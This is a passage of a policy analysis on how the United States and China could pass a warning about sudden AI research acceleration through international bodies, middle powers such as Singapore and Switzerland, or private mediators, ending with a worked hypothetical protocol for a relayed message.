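The International AI Safety Report grew out of the AI summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and Britain provides the secretariat. Shorter updates followed in October and November 2025, between the annual editions, because the field was changing too quickly for one report a year. Every government could learn from such an update at the same time that AI research was speeding up. But it would be a public assessment rather than a private warning, and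 it would rest on what laboratories had already chosen to publish.

The network of national institutes has the strongest technical staff. It launched in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in late 2025. The American and British institutes test some companies' models before release under voluntary agreements, so their experts see things the public doesn't. The network has also run joint tests in several languages, which is useful practice in agreeing on a measurement. But Beijing would have little reason to treat the network's findings as neutral, because China isn't a member and most members are American allies.

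The newest body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), has the opposite problem. China proposed it in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia among the signatories. Iran and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

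WAICO's official purpose is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, but its functions are narrower. According to RCC, a grouping of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, the main ones are harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. None of these involves passing confidential warnings between governments. WAICO also isn't fully running yet. China was the first to ratify the agreement, in November, and Cao and Sun (2026), in *Foreign Ministry: More Countries Welcome to Join the World AI Cooperation Organization*, report that China is still working to get the body into operation, with a focus on helping developing countries.

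UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing of WAICO and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi Jinping launched in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). This encouragement might help WAICO pass warnings to its own members. But China would gain nothing by using it to warn Washington, because American officials would regard a message from Shanghai as a message from China.

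### What outsiders can see

WHO and the IAEA can challenge a government's account because the government can't control all the evidence. Winds carried radioactive dust from Chernobyl to Sweden, and passengers carried the new coronavirus from Wuhan to Bangkok. A government that expects others to find out anyway has less to lose by reporting early. A receiver that can make its own measurements doesn't have to trust whoever passes on the warning.

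AI research leaves weaker traces. Satellites can photograph data centres and power stations, but not what the computers inside are doing. A burst of AI-run research and a busy month of serving customers might look much the same from orbit. Published papers and newly released models are better evidence, but they appear late and companies choose what to release. A laboratory could in principle use its best model internally for months before a foreign expert could test it.

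Information about AI progress can still get out, because employees move between companies, give interviews and sometimes alert journalists or officials. A body with WHO's right to follow up rumours could ask a government about such a report. If the government denied it, though, the body would have no evidence comparable to the Thai patient. A health-style system for AI would therefore depend heavily on inspectors or cooperative companies, whereas WHO could often rely on sick travellers to reveal an outbreak.

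Governments seldom allow that much inspection. According to Carnegie and Carson's draft, the main reason is that they fear others will turn an organisation's power to collect sensitive information against them. In January 1999, for example, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect a team of foreign specialists asking to see inside their AI companies, and American officials would suspect a team with Chinese members.

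### Would Washington and Beijing use one?

An international body has some advantages as a messenger. It can stay in contact with both governments when their leaders aren't speaking to each other, and it has no AI companies to promote. A government can also sometimes accept from the UN what it would have to reject from a rival, as Khrushchev did.

American policy is the most immediate obstacle. The Trump administration opposes global AI rules, and in January 2026 it left WHO and ordered withdrawals from dozens of other international bodies. Its officials would find it hard to ask such a body to carry their most sensitive message about AI.

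But they object mainly to bodies that make rules, and an office that only passes on messages would not make any. The United States remains in the IAEA and in the network of AI institutes, so it tolerates technical bodies it finds useful. A later administration might accept a small, confidential office with no power to regulate, and even this one might after a bad scare. There is no sign that anyone in Washington is proposing such an office.

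China would probably find the idea easier to support in public, since it favours a larger UN role in AI. But its conduct in January 2020 is a reason to doubt that it would report freely on its own laboratories. There is also little reason to expect the United States to be frank about a company it thinks is winning the race. If neither side told the body the truth, its reports would give both a false sense of safety.

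An international body could pass on a warning within hours if it didn't have to vouch for it. Panels and assemblies are slow because many governments have to agree on a text, but Thant didn't need anyone's agreement, and the IAEA's duty to forward a notification doesn't depend on a vote. Vouching for a warning would take longer because the body would have to examine the evidence. METR took about eleven weeks to study a single company that was cooperating.

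Secrecy is harder to fix, because the location of the office matters. Carnegie and Carson cite the view that most diplomats in New York assume the United States routinely intercepts their communications. Chinese officials would assume the same about anything they sent through UN headquarters, and American officials would expect China to intercept messages sent through an office in Shanghai. Vienna or Geneva might carry less risk. The large number of members creates a separate danger, since a notification system like the nuclear one tells many governments at once. An American warning meant for Beijing could reach Moscow and Tehran the same day, and perhaps leak to the press by the next.

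For these reasons, the secretary-general's own office looks more useful than any of the AI bodies for carrying a message. It can speak to two leaders without informing the other 191 members, and it needs no new treaty. But it has no laboratory experts of its own to vouch for a claim about AI, and its influence depends heavily on who holds the post. Guterres's term ends on December 31, 2026, so his successor will have to build trust with both governments before either is likely to hand over a written warning.

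## Which countries could carry the warning?

Several countries could carry an AI acceleration warning between Washington and Beijing, but probably none could vouch for it alone. The obvious candidates are middle powers, states with diplomatic or technical weight that aren't among the leading AI powers. Unlike the UN secretary-general, a middle power can have its own AI experts and secure communications. But it also has alliances and companies, which give the receiver more reasons to be suspicious.

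### Five tests

A candidate country needs a leader, or someone close to that leader, who can speak privately with each president at short notice. An embassy in each capital isn't enough, because a warning that enters through a foreign ministry may stay there for days.

The receiver also has to trust the candidate. Kydd's work on biased mediators suggests that a friend of the receiver can be more believable than a neutral outsider. The choice of country therefore depends on who is sending the warning, since one that Washington trusts could help with a Chinese warning but be useless for an American one.

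To vouch for the claim, the intermediary needs people who can judge technical evidence. They would have to recognize, for instance, that a laboratory where AI writes most of the code isn't necessarily improving its models faster. The intermediary must also keep what it learns secret from newspapers, allies and foreign intelligence services, and it should have little to gain from the information. A government whose country has AI companies could pass them a useful research method, and one with a large investment fund could buy shares before the information became public.

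A country must pass all five tests to vouch for a warning, but it can skip the technical test if it only carries a sealed text, which also gives it little chance to profit.

### Where the tests conflict

Governments usually recruit good AI evaluators from nearby AI companies and universities, so the states best able to judge the evidence are often the ones with the most to gain from it. A state without an AI industry could hire foreigners, but most people with suitable experience have worked for American or Chinese companies, and the receiver would ask whose interests they served.

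The ties that give a country access to one power's evidence make the rival power less likely to trust its warning. American laboratories let British government testers examine unreleased models partly because Britain is an ally, and Beijing would discount the testers' findings because of that alliance. A Chinese laboratory would likewise be reluctant to open its records to a country friendly to the United States.

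American warnings face a further problem because nearly every country outside China that builds or tests advanced AI depends on American-designed chips, and Washington controls their export. The Biden administration's last export rule, in January 2025, would have capped sales to Switzerland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) while largely exempting Britain and South Korea. The Trump administration scrapped the rule that May, but it showed how quickly Washington could change a country's supply. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether one of these countries had endorsed an American warning to protect its chip supply.

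### The argument for technically able middle powers

Tran's *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), written for a conference on AI safety and ethics, is much more hopeful. It argues that some middle powers can mediate between the United States and China and certify AI systems across their competing rules.

The argument begins with the fact that nobody can fully explain how a large AI model reaches its answers. Tools for explaining a model produce a plausible account afterwards, and two tools can give contradictory accounts of the same answer. Companies and governments also have commercial and military reasons to keep their models secret. Regulators therefore check procedures instead, through testing, documentation and outside audits, much as drug regulators approve medicines whose workings scientists don't completely understand. This gives authority to whoever runs checks that others trust.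 Since Washington and Beijing can't verify each other's AI capabilities or promises, a capable country with ties to both, which Tran calls a "technological swing state", could do some of the checking for them.

Tran compares South Korea, Singapore and India, and finds that each gains influence in a different way:

| Country | Strategy | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Delays commitments and hedges | Won waivers from US export controls for Korean chip factories in China |
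| Singapore | Works with different partners on different tasks | Offers AI testing and audit procedures that fit several countries' rules |
| India | Changes the terms of the debate | Used the G20 presidency in 2023 to stress development and inclusion |

In none of these examples did a country certify one power's AI to the other or carry a confidential message. South Korea obtained its waivers by bargaining for its own companies. India's work at the G20 may have changed the wording of later agreements, but it is far easier to persuade governments to add a phrase about development than to persuade Beijing that an American laboratory has doubled its pace.

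The paper is also about a different kind of secret, one hidden inside a model that nobody can explain. A laboratory's pace of progress can be estimated without explaining its models, as METR did for Anthropic using internal records the company gave it. An intermediary's main obstacle would be getting permission to see such records, and a good reputation for certification helps with that only if the sender already wants to be checked.

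Tran acknowledges that three selected cases are only an initial exploration, that the paper doesn't offer a complete causal theory, and that it leaves out other rising technological powers such as the UAE. The choice of cases is probably the biggest weakness, since a study without any failed brokers can't show how often brokerage works. Some of the evidence was already out of date when the paper appeared. The paper counts South Korea's favoured status under the January 2025 chip rule as partial protection, although Washington had dropped the rule months earlier. All three of the paper's swing states now belong to an American-led technology grouping.

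### Choosing between Washington and Beijing

That grouping is Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of AI models, chips and critical minerals. Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom were among the countries that signed its declaration on December 12, according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). Computer Weekly reported that the UAE became the ninth signatory. The European Union signed on June 25, 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), and Startmag's *All about Pax Silica* counted 24 members that week.

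Membership in Pax Silica, the American-led grouping, is non-binding. Stanciuc (2026) describes shared investment opportunities for members and American pressure on them to coordinate export controls. Pakistan is a founding signatory of WAICO, China's rival grouping. Switzerland isn't on either grouping's published list.

In August, Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter telling 35 countries that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The countries had signed June's "AI Opportunity Statement" and form a looser group that includes Pax Silica's members. *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*, the Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, quotes the draft, which did not name China, as saying that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing".

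*US preparing AI ultimatum for 35 nations* (El-Taher, 2026) says the State Department had not sent the letter by August 16. As of early December, there is no public report that it has been sent since. The department may have sent a softer version privately, or shelved the idea when Trump and Xi agreed on an AI dialogue in September. Radio Azattyk's *Pax Silica or WAICO* mentions reports that Kazakhstan was being asked to decide, but those reports may refer only to the draft.

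Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) notes that it was also the first Central Asian member of Pax Silica. Belonging to both might make it a natural intermediary, but its double membership alarmed Washington, which values Kazakhstan mainly for its minerals. Other governments will have noticed that reaction.

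The pressure continued after the September thaw. On November 15, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting the technology and infrastructure behind advanced AI. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom among them. The declaration doesn't name China either, but it covers economic coercion and unauthorised technology transfers. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the signatories an "exclusive small circle". The newspaper belongs to China's science ministry, so the article is fair evidence of official irritation, but a short polemic doesn't prove that Chinese leaders would refuse a message from Singapore.

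Nothing in the published parts of the letter or the declaration forbids a Pax Silica member from carrying a message to Beijing. Membership is a bigger problem for vouching, because a member that confirmed an American claim would be endorsing a partner with which it coordinates technology policy. But Washington would find it easier to show secret evidence to a member, because members have promised to guard sensitive technology.

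### Six candidates compared

The ratings below are rough judgements from public facts. "Temptation" means how much a country could gain from the evidence if it saw it.

| Country | Access to both leaders | Trust in Beijing | Trust in Washington | Technical judgement | Secrecy | Temptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Good | Fair | Good | Good | Good | Moderate |
| Switzerland | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good, with one bad lapse | Low |
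| United Kingdom | Better in Washington | Poor | Very good | Very good | Good, but shares with US | High |
| South Korea | Good | Fair | Good | Good | Fair | High |
| UAE | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | High |
| Pakistan | Very good | Very good | Fair | Poor | Good in 1971 | Low, but might tell China |

Britain has volunteered most openly. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented the country in September as an honest broker for a global AI agreement. *Media: 2027 G20 summit's theme will be global AI standards* (Sputnik, 2026), a Russian state agency's summary of an article in The Economist, adds that Britain wants to mediate between the United States and China and to build on the research of its AI Security Institute. The institute gives Britain the best government evaluators of the six countries. Google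 DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, is based in London, which helps with recruitment but makes Britain a competitor.

Burnham's diplomacy sends Beijing mixed signals. The same week, Burnham announced an AI defence partnership with the United States in a first UN speech, according to *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026). Britain has also ordered its telecoms companies to remove equipment made by China's Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. British and American intelligence services share so much that a Chinese laboratory that opened its records to British experts would have to assume that Washington would see the records.

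EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the agreement Burnham wants would include incident reporting and independent safety checks. Enikos' *'Coalition of the Willing' for AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very tight timetable. Britain might still host useful talks at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, because hosting a negotiation on common rules requires much less trust than confirming a rival's secret.

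South Korea has technical depth and strong ties to both powers. Trump and Xi held their October 2025 meeting in Busan. Tran describes South Korea as the second-largest chip producer, with over 60% of the world's memory chips, and says more than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024. But the country hosts some 28,500 American troops, and its AI companies need American processors. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, agreed in 2025 to supply South Korea with more than 260,000 of them. Seoul also knows that Beijing may retaliate if displeased, because China punished South Korean businesses after Seoul accepted an American missile-defence system in 2016.

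A receiver would find South Korea's motives hard to read. If a warning led both powers to slow down, they would buy fewer memory chips, so endorsing it would cost South Korea some sales, which would make the endorsement more believable. If the warning started a race instead, Samsung and SK Hynix would sell more. Beijing could correct for South Korea's bias if it knew the direction, but it would first have to guess how Seoul expected it to react.

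The UAE has useful experience as an intermediary. In March 2025 one of its senior diplomats took a letter from Trump to Tehran, and it has helped Russia and Ukraine exchange thousands of prisoners. It has also trained its own AI models, but its AI ambitions depend on US goodwill. In November 2025 the US government allowed the Emirati company G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips, after G42 had removed Chinese equipment and sold its Chinese investments to reassure the Americans. The UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, chairs both G42 and MGX, an investment fund that owns part of OpenAI. Secret evidence about an AI laboratory would almost certainly have great financial value to an official in his position.

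Pakistan passed messages for Washington in 1971 and 2026, its army chief can reach Trump, and China supplied about four-fifths of the weapons it imported between 2020 and 2024. It has no AI laboratory near the frontier and no known government team that could assess one. It could deliver a sealed American text to Xi with little risk of being rebuffed. If it carried a Chinese warning, Washington would suspect it of doing its main arms supplier a favour, and Pakistan couldn't answer technical questions about the warning.

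Singapore comes closest to passing every test. Its data centres and research institutes give it a reasonable number of experts, and in 2025 it brought researchers from American and Chinese institutions together to agree on priorities for AI safety research. American and Chinese defence officials regularly meet at an annual security conference there. Its government-backed language model, Sea-Lion, has been built on both American and Chinese models. In September 2026 Singapore joined 20 other countries in a call for control of the most advanced AI, which Britain, the United States and China did not sign. The signatories want UN members to consider a body that would convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

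Singapore's weaknesses are its size and its exposure to both powers. It depends on American processors, and in 2025 its prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. The case suggests Singapore takes American export controls seriously, which will please Washington more than Beijing. Singapore also signed the November declaration. It could probably confirm to Beijing that a warning was authentic and that the evidence was not obviously absurd. To endorse the figures firmly, it would need more access than any laboratory is known to have given it.

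Pakistan and Singapore look like the best carriers for an American warning, and Singapore looks like the least bad choice to vouch for it. Singapore or Switzerland would be a better carrier than Pakistan for a Chinese warning. A sender could also ask Singaporean experts to examine the evidence and a leader whom the receiver likes to deliver the result. That would reveal the secret to a second government, and the receiver would still have to trust the experts.

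### Is Switzerland still neutral?

Switzerland's usefulness as an intermediary depends on whether the receiver considers it neutral enough. On February 28, 2022, four days after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Swiss government adopted the European Union's sanctions against Russia. Ukraine later asked Switzerland to represent it in Moscow as its protecting power, but Russia refused in August. A Russian foreign ministry spokesman said Switzerland had lost its neutral status and could neither mediate nor represent Ukraine's interests.

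The Swiss had a good legal answer, because the law of neutrality forbids military support for a country at war but not economic sanctions. Switzerland had also applied the military rule strictly, annoying its neighbours by refusing to let Germany pass Swiss-made ammunition on to Ukraine. None of this helped, because Russia could withhold its consent without a sound legal reason.

Russia's refusal was also selective, because Russia kept Switzerland as its own protecting power in Georgia, a role the Swiss have had since 2009. Moscow may have objected less to Switzerland itself than to giving Ukraine official representation in Russia, and used the sanctions as a convenient reason to refuse.

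Beijing has less reason to complain about Switzerland, which recognised the People's Republic in January 1950, has had a free-trade agreement with it since 2014, and did not copy the EU's 2021 sanctions on Chinese officials over abuses in Xinjiang. But American trade pressure has begun to affect Swiss policy. In its *Declaration by Switzerland* (2026), the Swiss Federal Council promised to make it easier to sell American cars and medical devices if Washington kept to the agreed tariffs. It also intends to stop guaranteeing equal treatment in central government purchasing to countries without binding procurement commitments, which could hurt Chinese bidders. The declaration isn't legally binding and doesn't mention AI or chips, but a Chinese official could cite it as evidence that Washington can extract concessions from Bern.

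An older scandal matters more to whether Switzerland could keep a warning secret. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to many governments. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Switzerland's intelligence service had known about this since 1993. China would probably insist on using its own encryption for anything it sent through the Swiss, a precaution a careful sender would take even without this history.

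Switzerland has more AI capacity than its size suggests. Its two federal technology institutes and the national supercomputing centre released an open language model, Apertus, in 2025. They trained it on a Swiss supercomputer with about 10,000 Nvidia processors, so Switzerland has its own expertise but relies on American chips. It has little temptation to misuse evidence because it has no national AI company competing with OpenAI or DeepSeek. However, its government has few specialists who have tested unreleased models.

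Switzerland is strongest as a host. American and Chinese officials held their May 2024 AI talks in Geneva, and Bessent went there a year later to negotiate a tariff truce with China. The Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025) announced plans for an AI summit in the same city. Such a summit would give two officials an unremarkable reason to be in the same building, where they could exchange a warning informally without Switzerland having to read, carry or defend it.

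### Private mediators

Private organisations can also bring rivals together, and a government is less embarrassed if contact through them becomes public. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that the Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, had arranged two meetings in Geneva in 2023 between Chinese experts and staff of American AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials in Washington and Beijing knew about the meetings. A group like this can carry an informal question, a technical paper or a hint that an official would welcome a call. But it has no authority to make promises on a government's behalf, and no government has to answer for what it says. A receiver would also find it hard to know whether a message came from the president or was only the opinion of a well-connected adviser. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, another private mediator in Geneva, helped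 Indonesia and rebels in Aceh reach a ceasefire in December 2002, but it could do little to hold the two sides to the deal, which collapsed within six months. For an AI acceleration warning, a private group is most useful for arranging a meeting where an official can deliver the message in person.

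## How would a relayed warning be sent, step by step?

In a hypothetical case, American officials conclude in March 2027 that AI systems have tripled the pace of research at the country's leading laboratory, and they decide to warn China. Beijing has stopped taking American calls because of a new dispute over chips, so Washington asks Singapore to carry the message.

The unanswered calls in this case have real precedents. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, note that Beijing left calls unanswered in 2001, after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan Island. China left the two countries' defence telephone line dormant during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and again during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. Karson and Koh propose a new line for AI incidents, but they define an incident as a discrete event that endangers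 life or property, so this line would also not cover a warning about the pace of AI development.

In the table, "inference" marks a choice that no known case has tested.

| Step | Choice in the invented case | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The president approves the text and names one official to answer questions | Precedent: in 1970 Zhou Enlai named the leaders he spoke for. The named official is inference |
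| Content | A claim with a range, intentions and a request | Inference |
| Carriers | Singapore takes the text, Switzerland only a code for checking it | Precedent for two carriers, inference for the code |
| Wording | Washington fixes the English and Chinese texts | Precedent for verbatim delivery, inference for two texts |
| Proof of origin | A known envoy, a private reference and the code | Precedent, except for the code |
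| Reading back | Chinese officials restate the message before the envoy leaves | Partial precedent from 1971 |
| Reply | Acknowledgement in one day, answer in seven | Inference |
| Direct talks | Two named officials meet | Precedent from 1971 |

### Who approves the text, and what does it say?

The president has to approve the message, so that Beijing can't mistake it for the view of one faction. *hotline*, n2vi's published code for a proposed crisis line between nuclear-armed states, would restrict that line to heads of government and their official successors, on the grounds that uncertainty about who speaks for a country "would undermine and negate the entire concept".

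Beijing will have questions, though, and presidents are slow to reach, so the president also names one official who may answer within written limits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026) describes a February 2026 workshop in Geneva where David Helvey, a former Pentagon official, made a similar point. He said that hotlines depend on authority that leaders have delegated in advance, and that even the best equipment fails if the person at the other end hesitates to respond.

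The laboratory may check the draft for trade secrets but may not change its conclusion. The secretary of state also has to know about the message, since a careless press statement could contradict it, as happened in 1971. The text might read:

> AI systems now do most of the research at one American laboratory. In the six months to February, the laboratory found improvements in method about three times as fast as a year earlier (probably between 2 and 4.5 times). Its computing power grew at the usual rate. No harmful incident has occurred. The United States is considering limiting the pace of this work but has not decided whether to do so. It does not intend to use its lead for military advantage. We ask you to look for the same signs in your own laboratories and to name an official who can meet ours. Because these figures will soon be out of date, we would welcome an answer within seven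 days.

The message specifies what has tripled, because "three times as fast" could also describe the amount of code the laboratory writes or the overall improvement of its models. It distinguishes considering a limit from deciding on one, which leaves an eager mediator less room to promise more than the message offers. It also avoids "super intelligence", a term only the White House uses.

Agreed definitions would help. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the two countries to define "meaningful human control" jointly, so that they can't use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. "Pace of research" is at least as vague. Karson and Koh suggest basing a standard form for notifications on existing frameworks for recording AI incidents and harms, but those frameworks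 cover things that have already gone wrong, so someone would have to add an entry for the pace of research.

### How much should Singapore see?

| | Sealed text | Open text | Open text with evidence it may check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Singapore can do | Deliver it and confirm who sent it | Also catch a mistranslation and answer simple questions | Also vouch for the claim |
| What it learns | That Washington has something urgent to tell Beijing | The laboratory's pace and American intentions | How the laboratory measures its progress, and perhaps how it achieves it |
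| What it could leak | That a message exists | The whole warning | Research methods |
| What it could exploit | Very little | Advance knowledge, for example by buying shares | Methods that its own companies could use |

A sealed letter protects the message best, but the sender may be tempted to explain it, as Kissinger did with his envelope in December 1970. The intermediary government may also refuse to deliver a letter that might be an ultimatum. Washington could address this by telling Singapore that the letter concerns AI and contains no threat.

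Singapore is a more useful carrier if its envoy can read the message, because the envoy can then explain that it doesn't report an accident. Washington should ask for a short list of the people who will read the message, though it can't enforce the list.

Most of the risk lies in the evidence, which is also slow to examine, as METR's work at Anthropic showed. In this case, Washington sends the open text at once and offers an inspection afterwards. Two Singaporean experts visit the laboratory, choose which records to open and take no files away. They then send both governments one of three sentences agreed in advance: the evidence supports at least a doubling, it does not, or they could not tell.

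The idea of fixed sentences comes from nuclear hotlines. Steins (2025), in *Securing the Signal*, suggests preset codes that stand for particular messages, such as "No launch detected", to reduce ambiguity under pressure. Fixed sentences also suit an inspection because an expert who may send only one of three can't reveal a research method in the report, though the expert will still remember what they saw.

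### One carrier or two?

Using two carriers has a good precedent, since Kissinger could check Pakistan's version of one Chinese reply against Romania's. Washington can do this without revealing the warning to a second government if the second carrier takes only a code. In this case, a Swiss diplomat hands the Chinese foreign ministry a card with 64 letters and digits, calculated from the text that Singapore is carrying. Beijing can use the code to check that Singapore delivered exactly what Washington wrote. Switzerland learns only that the two governments are communicating.

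### A code that fixes the text

Cryptographers call this a commitment. A public formula called a hash function turns a document of any length into a short code. Changing one comma produces a completely different code, and if the formula is sound, there is no practical way to find a second document with the same code. Someone who receives the code today and the document next year can repeat the calculation to check whether the document has changed.

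The sender has to add random data to the document before calculating the code. Suppose the governments had adopted a standard form in which only the laboratory and the figure vary. With three laboratories and every figure from 1.5 to 5.0 in steps of a tenth, there are 108 possible messages. A Swiss official could calculate the code for each in under a second and see which one matched. Adding a long string of random characters makes this guessing infeasible. The sender includes the string with the text sent through Singapore, so that Beijing can calculate the code too.

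Even an extra space in a retyped copy changes the code and could spoil the check, so Beijing needs the original file. Its security staff will want to open that file on a computer that isn't connected to anything else. They should also try the formula on a harmless text beforehand, or they may mistake a formatting error for tampering.

A commitment shows that the text was fixed by a certain date, but not that it is true, because a government could commit to invented figures just as easily. The government could also deposit ten codes for ten different forecasts and later open only the one that came true, so the receiver has to know how many codes exist.

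Washington can still use a second code, this one for a technical annex containing the laboratory's measurements. It gives Beijing the code but withholds the annex for a year, until the methods are no longer worth stealing. Beijing can then confirm that the measurements existed in March 2027 and compare them with what it has learned since. This may help Beijing decide whether to believe the next warning, though it comes too late for the first.

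### Wording in two languages

Washington should write the Chinese text itself and state that both versions are official. If it sends only English, somebody in Singapore or Beijing will choose the Chinese words, and in 1950 a great deal depended on what one Chinese verb meant. A second translator who hasn't seen the English should translate the Chinese back, so the drafters can compare the two English versions. They should take particular care with "considering" a limit, because the wrong Chinese phrase could sound like a polite refusal.

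Even a message meant for verbatim delivery can change. In *Message from Premier Zhou Enlai*, Zhou (1971) wrote that "public arrangements" for a visit could be made through Yahya Khan. Kissinger described the message to Ambassador Farland sixteen days later, and the record of their conversation, in the file released by the CIA, has "proper arrangements" instead. Either Kissinger or the note-taker probably made a mistake. It did no harm, since Nixon was about to ask for secrecy anyway, but it removed an important detail about whether the arrangements would be public.

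### Proof of origin

Beijing also has to know that the message comes from Washington. A phone call from Singapore's prime minister is no longer enough by itself, because the caller could be an impostor. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's account of the Geneva workshop, a Russian prankster posed as the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, in a call with Poland's then president, Andrzej Duda.

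Steins proposes fingerprint, iris or voice checks on leaders' devices. These would suit a direct line better than a relayed letter, because Beijing can't use a scan made in Washington to check a letter that has since passed through Singapore. Voice is also a weak choice because Steins rates its risk of misuse as high.

Older methods work well for proving that the warning is real. Singapore sends an envoy whom Chinese leaders already know, and the letter mentions something Trump and Xi said to each other in private. The American and Chinese messages of 1970 and 1971 used similar references. A forger would need to know the private remark, fool or recruit the envoy, and get a matching code to Beijing through Switzerland.

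### Reading the text back

Before the envoy leaves, a Chinese official restates in Chinese what has tripled, what Washington has decided, what it is asking for and by when. The envoy compares each point with the written text and reports any difference to Washington the same day. This check would probably have caught the sentence that an Indian official left out in 1951.

Pakistan did something similar in 1971, but too late to be useful. On May 5, Ambassador Hilaly gave the White House the exact wording he had used for Nixon's thanks to Zhou in his cable to Yahya. Yahya had already given the message to the Chinese ambassador on May 1, so any mistake would already have been in Beijing for four days. Kissinger soon added a better safeguard by arranging for Farland to receive a copy of everything Kissinger gave Yahya, according to the same CIA file. In the invented case, the American ambassador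 in Singapore holds a copy for the same purpose.

The recipient of a reply should also restate it. Steins describes an exchange between American and Russian forces in Syria over a special line for avoiding clashes. Russia warned the Americans to leave a position before an attack, and the Americans answered that they were holding it. Russia misread their intent, attacked, and suffered dozens of casualties. If it really was a misunderstanding, requiring a Russian officer to restate the answer as "you will fight if we come" might have stopped the attack. But Steins also writes that Russia had been using the line for ambiguous threats, and restating a message doesn't help when neither side believes the other.

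### A route and a deadline for the answer

The letter should invite Beijing to answer either directly or through Singapore. Insisting on a direct answer would force Chinese leaders to end their refusal to talk before they had decided what to say.

Washington asks for an acknowledgement within a day, which commits Beijing to nothing, and an answer within seven days. The deadlines are separate because Chinese officials can confirm receipt much sooner than they can answer. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate with the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". The White House also replied in two steps in 1971, when it thanked Zhou first and answered him twelve days later.

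A deadline may sound like an ultimatum, so the letter gives a reason for it and attaches no penalty. Zhou took the opposite approach in 1971, telling Nixon that the matter could wait if the time wasn't right. If Beijing stays silent, Singapore asks once whether the letter reached Xi. On the eighth day the American ambassador delivers a copy to the foreign ministry.

### What does the delay cost?

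Zhou's message was dated April 21, 1971, and the Americans replied 19 days later, on May 10. If research runs at three times its old speed, a laboratory does as much in 19 days as it used to do in 57.

| Delay | Days | Research at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou's message to the American reply, 1971 | 19 | 57 days |
| The same, until the reply reached China's ambassador | 28 | 84 days |
| American note of December 1970 to the arrival of Zhou's answer | 132 | 396 days |
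| METR's study of Anthropic | about 77 | about 231 days |
| Invented case, from approval to a Chinese answer | 11 | 33 days |

The invented timetable allows two days for translation and checking, two for the envoy to reach Beijing and seven for the answer.

These figures overstate how much the models improve, because part of the improvement comes from growing computing power, which hasn't sped up. Cotra's estimates of how much research and computing power each contribute imply that tripling the pace of research makes overall progress about 2 to 2.3 times as fast. In the 19 days, the models would then improve as much as they would have in about 38 to 44 days at the old rate.

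Some parts of the warning will also go out of date sooner than others. The claim that "research here has tripled" will probably still be true after 19 days, but a proposal to hold models at their present level may by then concern models that no longer lead the field. If Washington is short of time, it should send the claim first and leave the detailed terms for the meeting.

In 1971, Zhou's message spent six of the 19 days in transit, and the other 13 passed in Washington before Kissinger handed over the reply, so a faster carrier would have saved little time. A government that wants to save time should prepare its text and choose its officials before it has anything to report.

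### From letters to a meeting

The letter should try to set up direct contact, so that further letters are unnecessary. Zhou wrote that only direct discussions between senior officials could settle the main question. In *Message from President Nixon to Zhou Enlai*, Nixon (1971) agreed and proposed a meeting that would also "establish reliable contact" with Chinese leaders. From then on, Yahya's main job was to arrange the journey.

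In the invented case, the two officials meet in Singapore, each with a technical adviser. For their own channel, Karson and Koh suggest pairing the State Department with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests American models, and China's foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. The advisers are essential because the diplomats could otherwise spend a day discussing different meanings of "pace".

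The first meeting should also fix the date of the second. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren use a long-running US–China maritime safety arrangement to argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. Once the officials can phone each other directly, Singapore has no reason to see anything more, though it will still know what it has already read.

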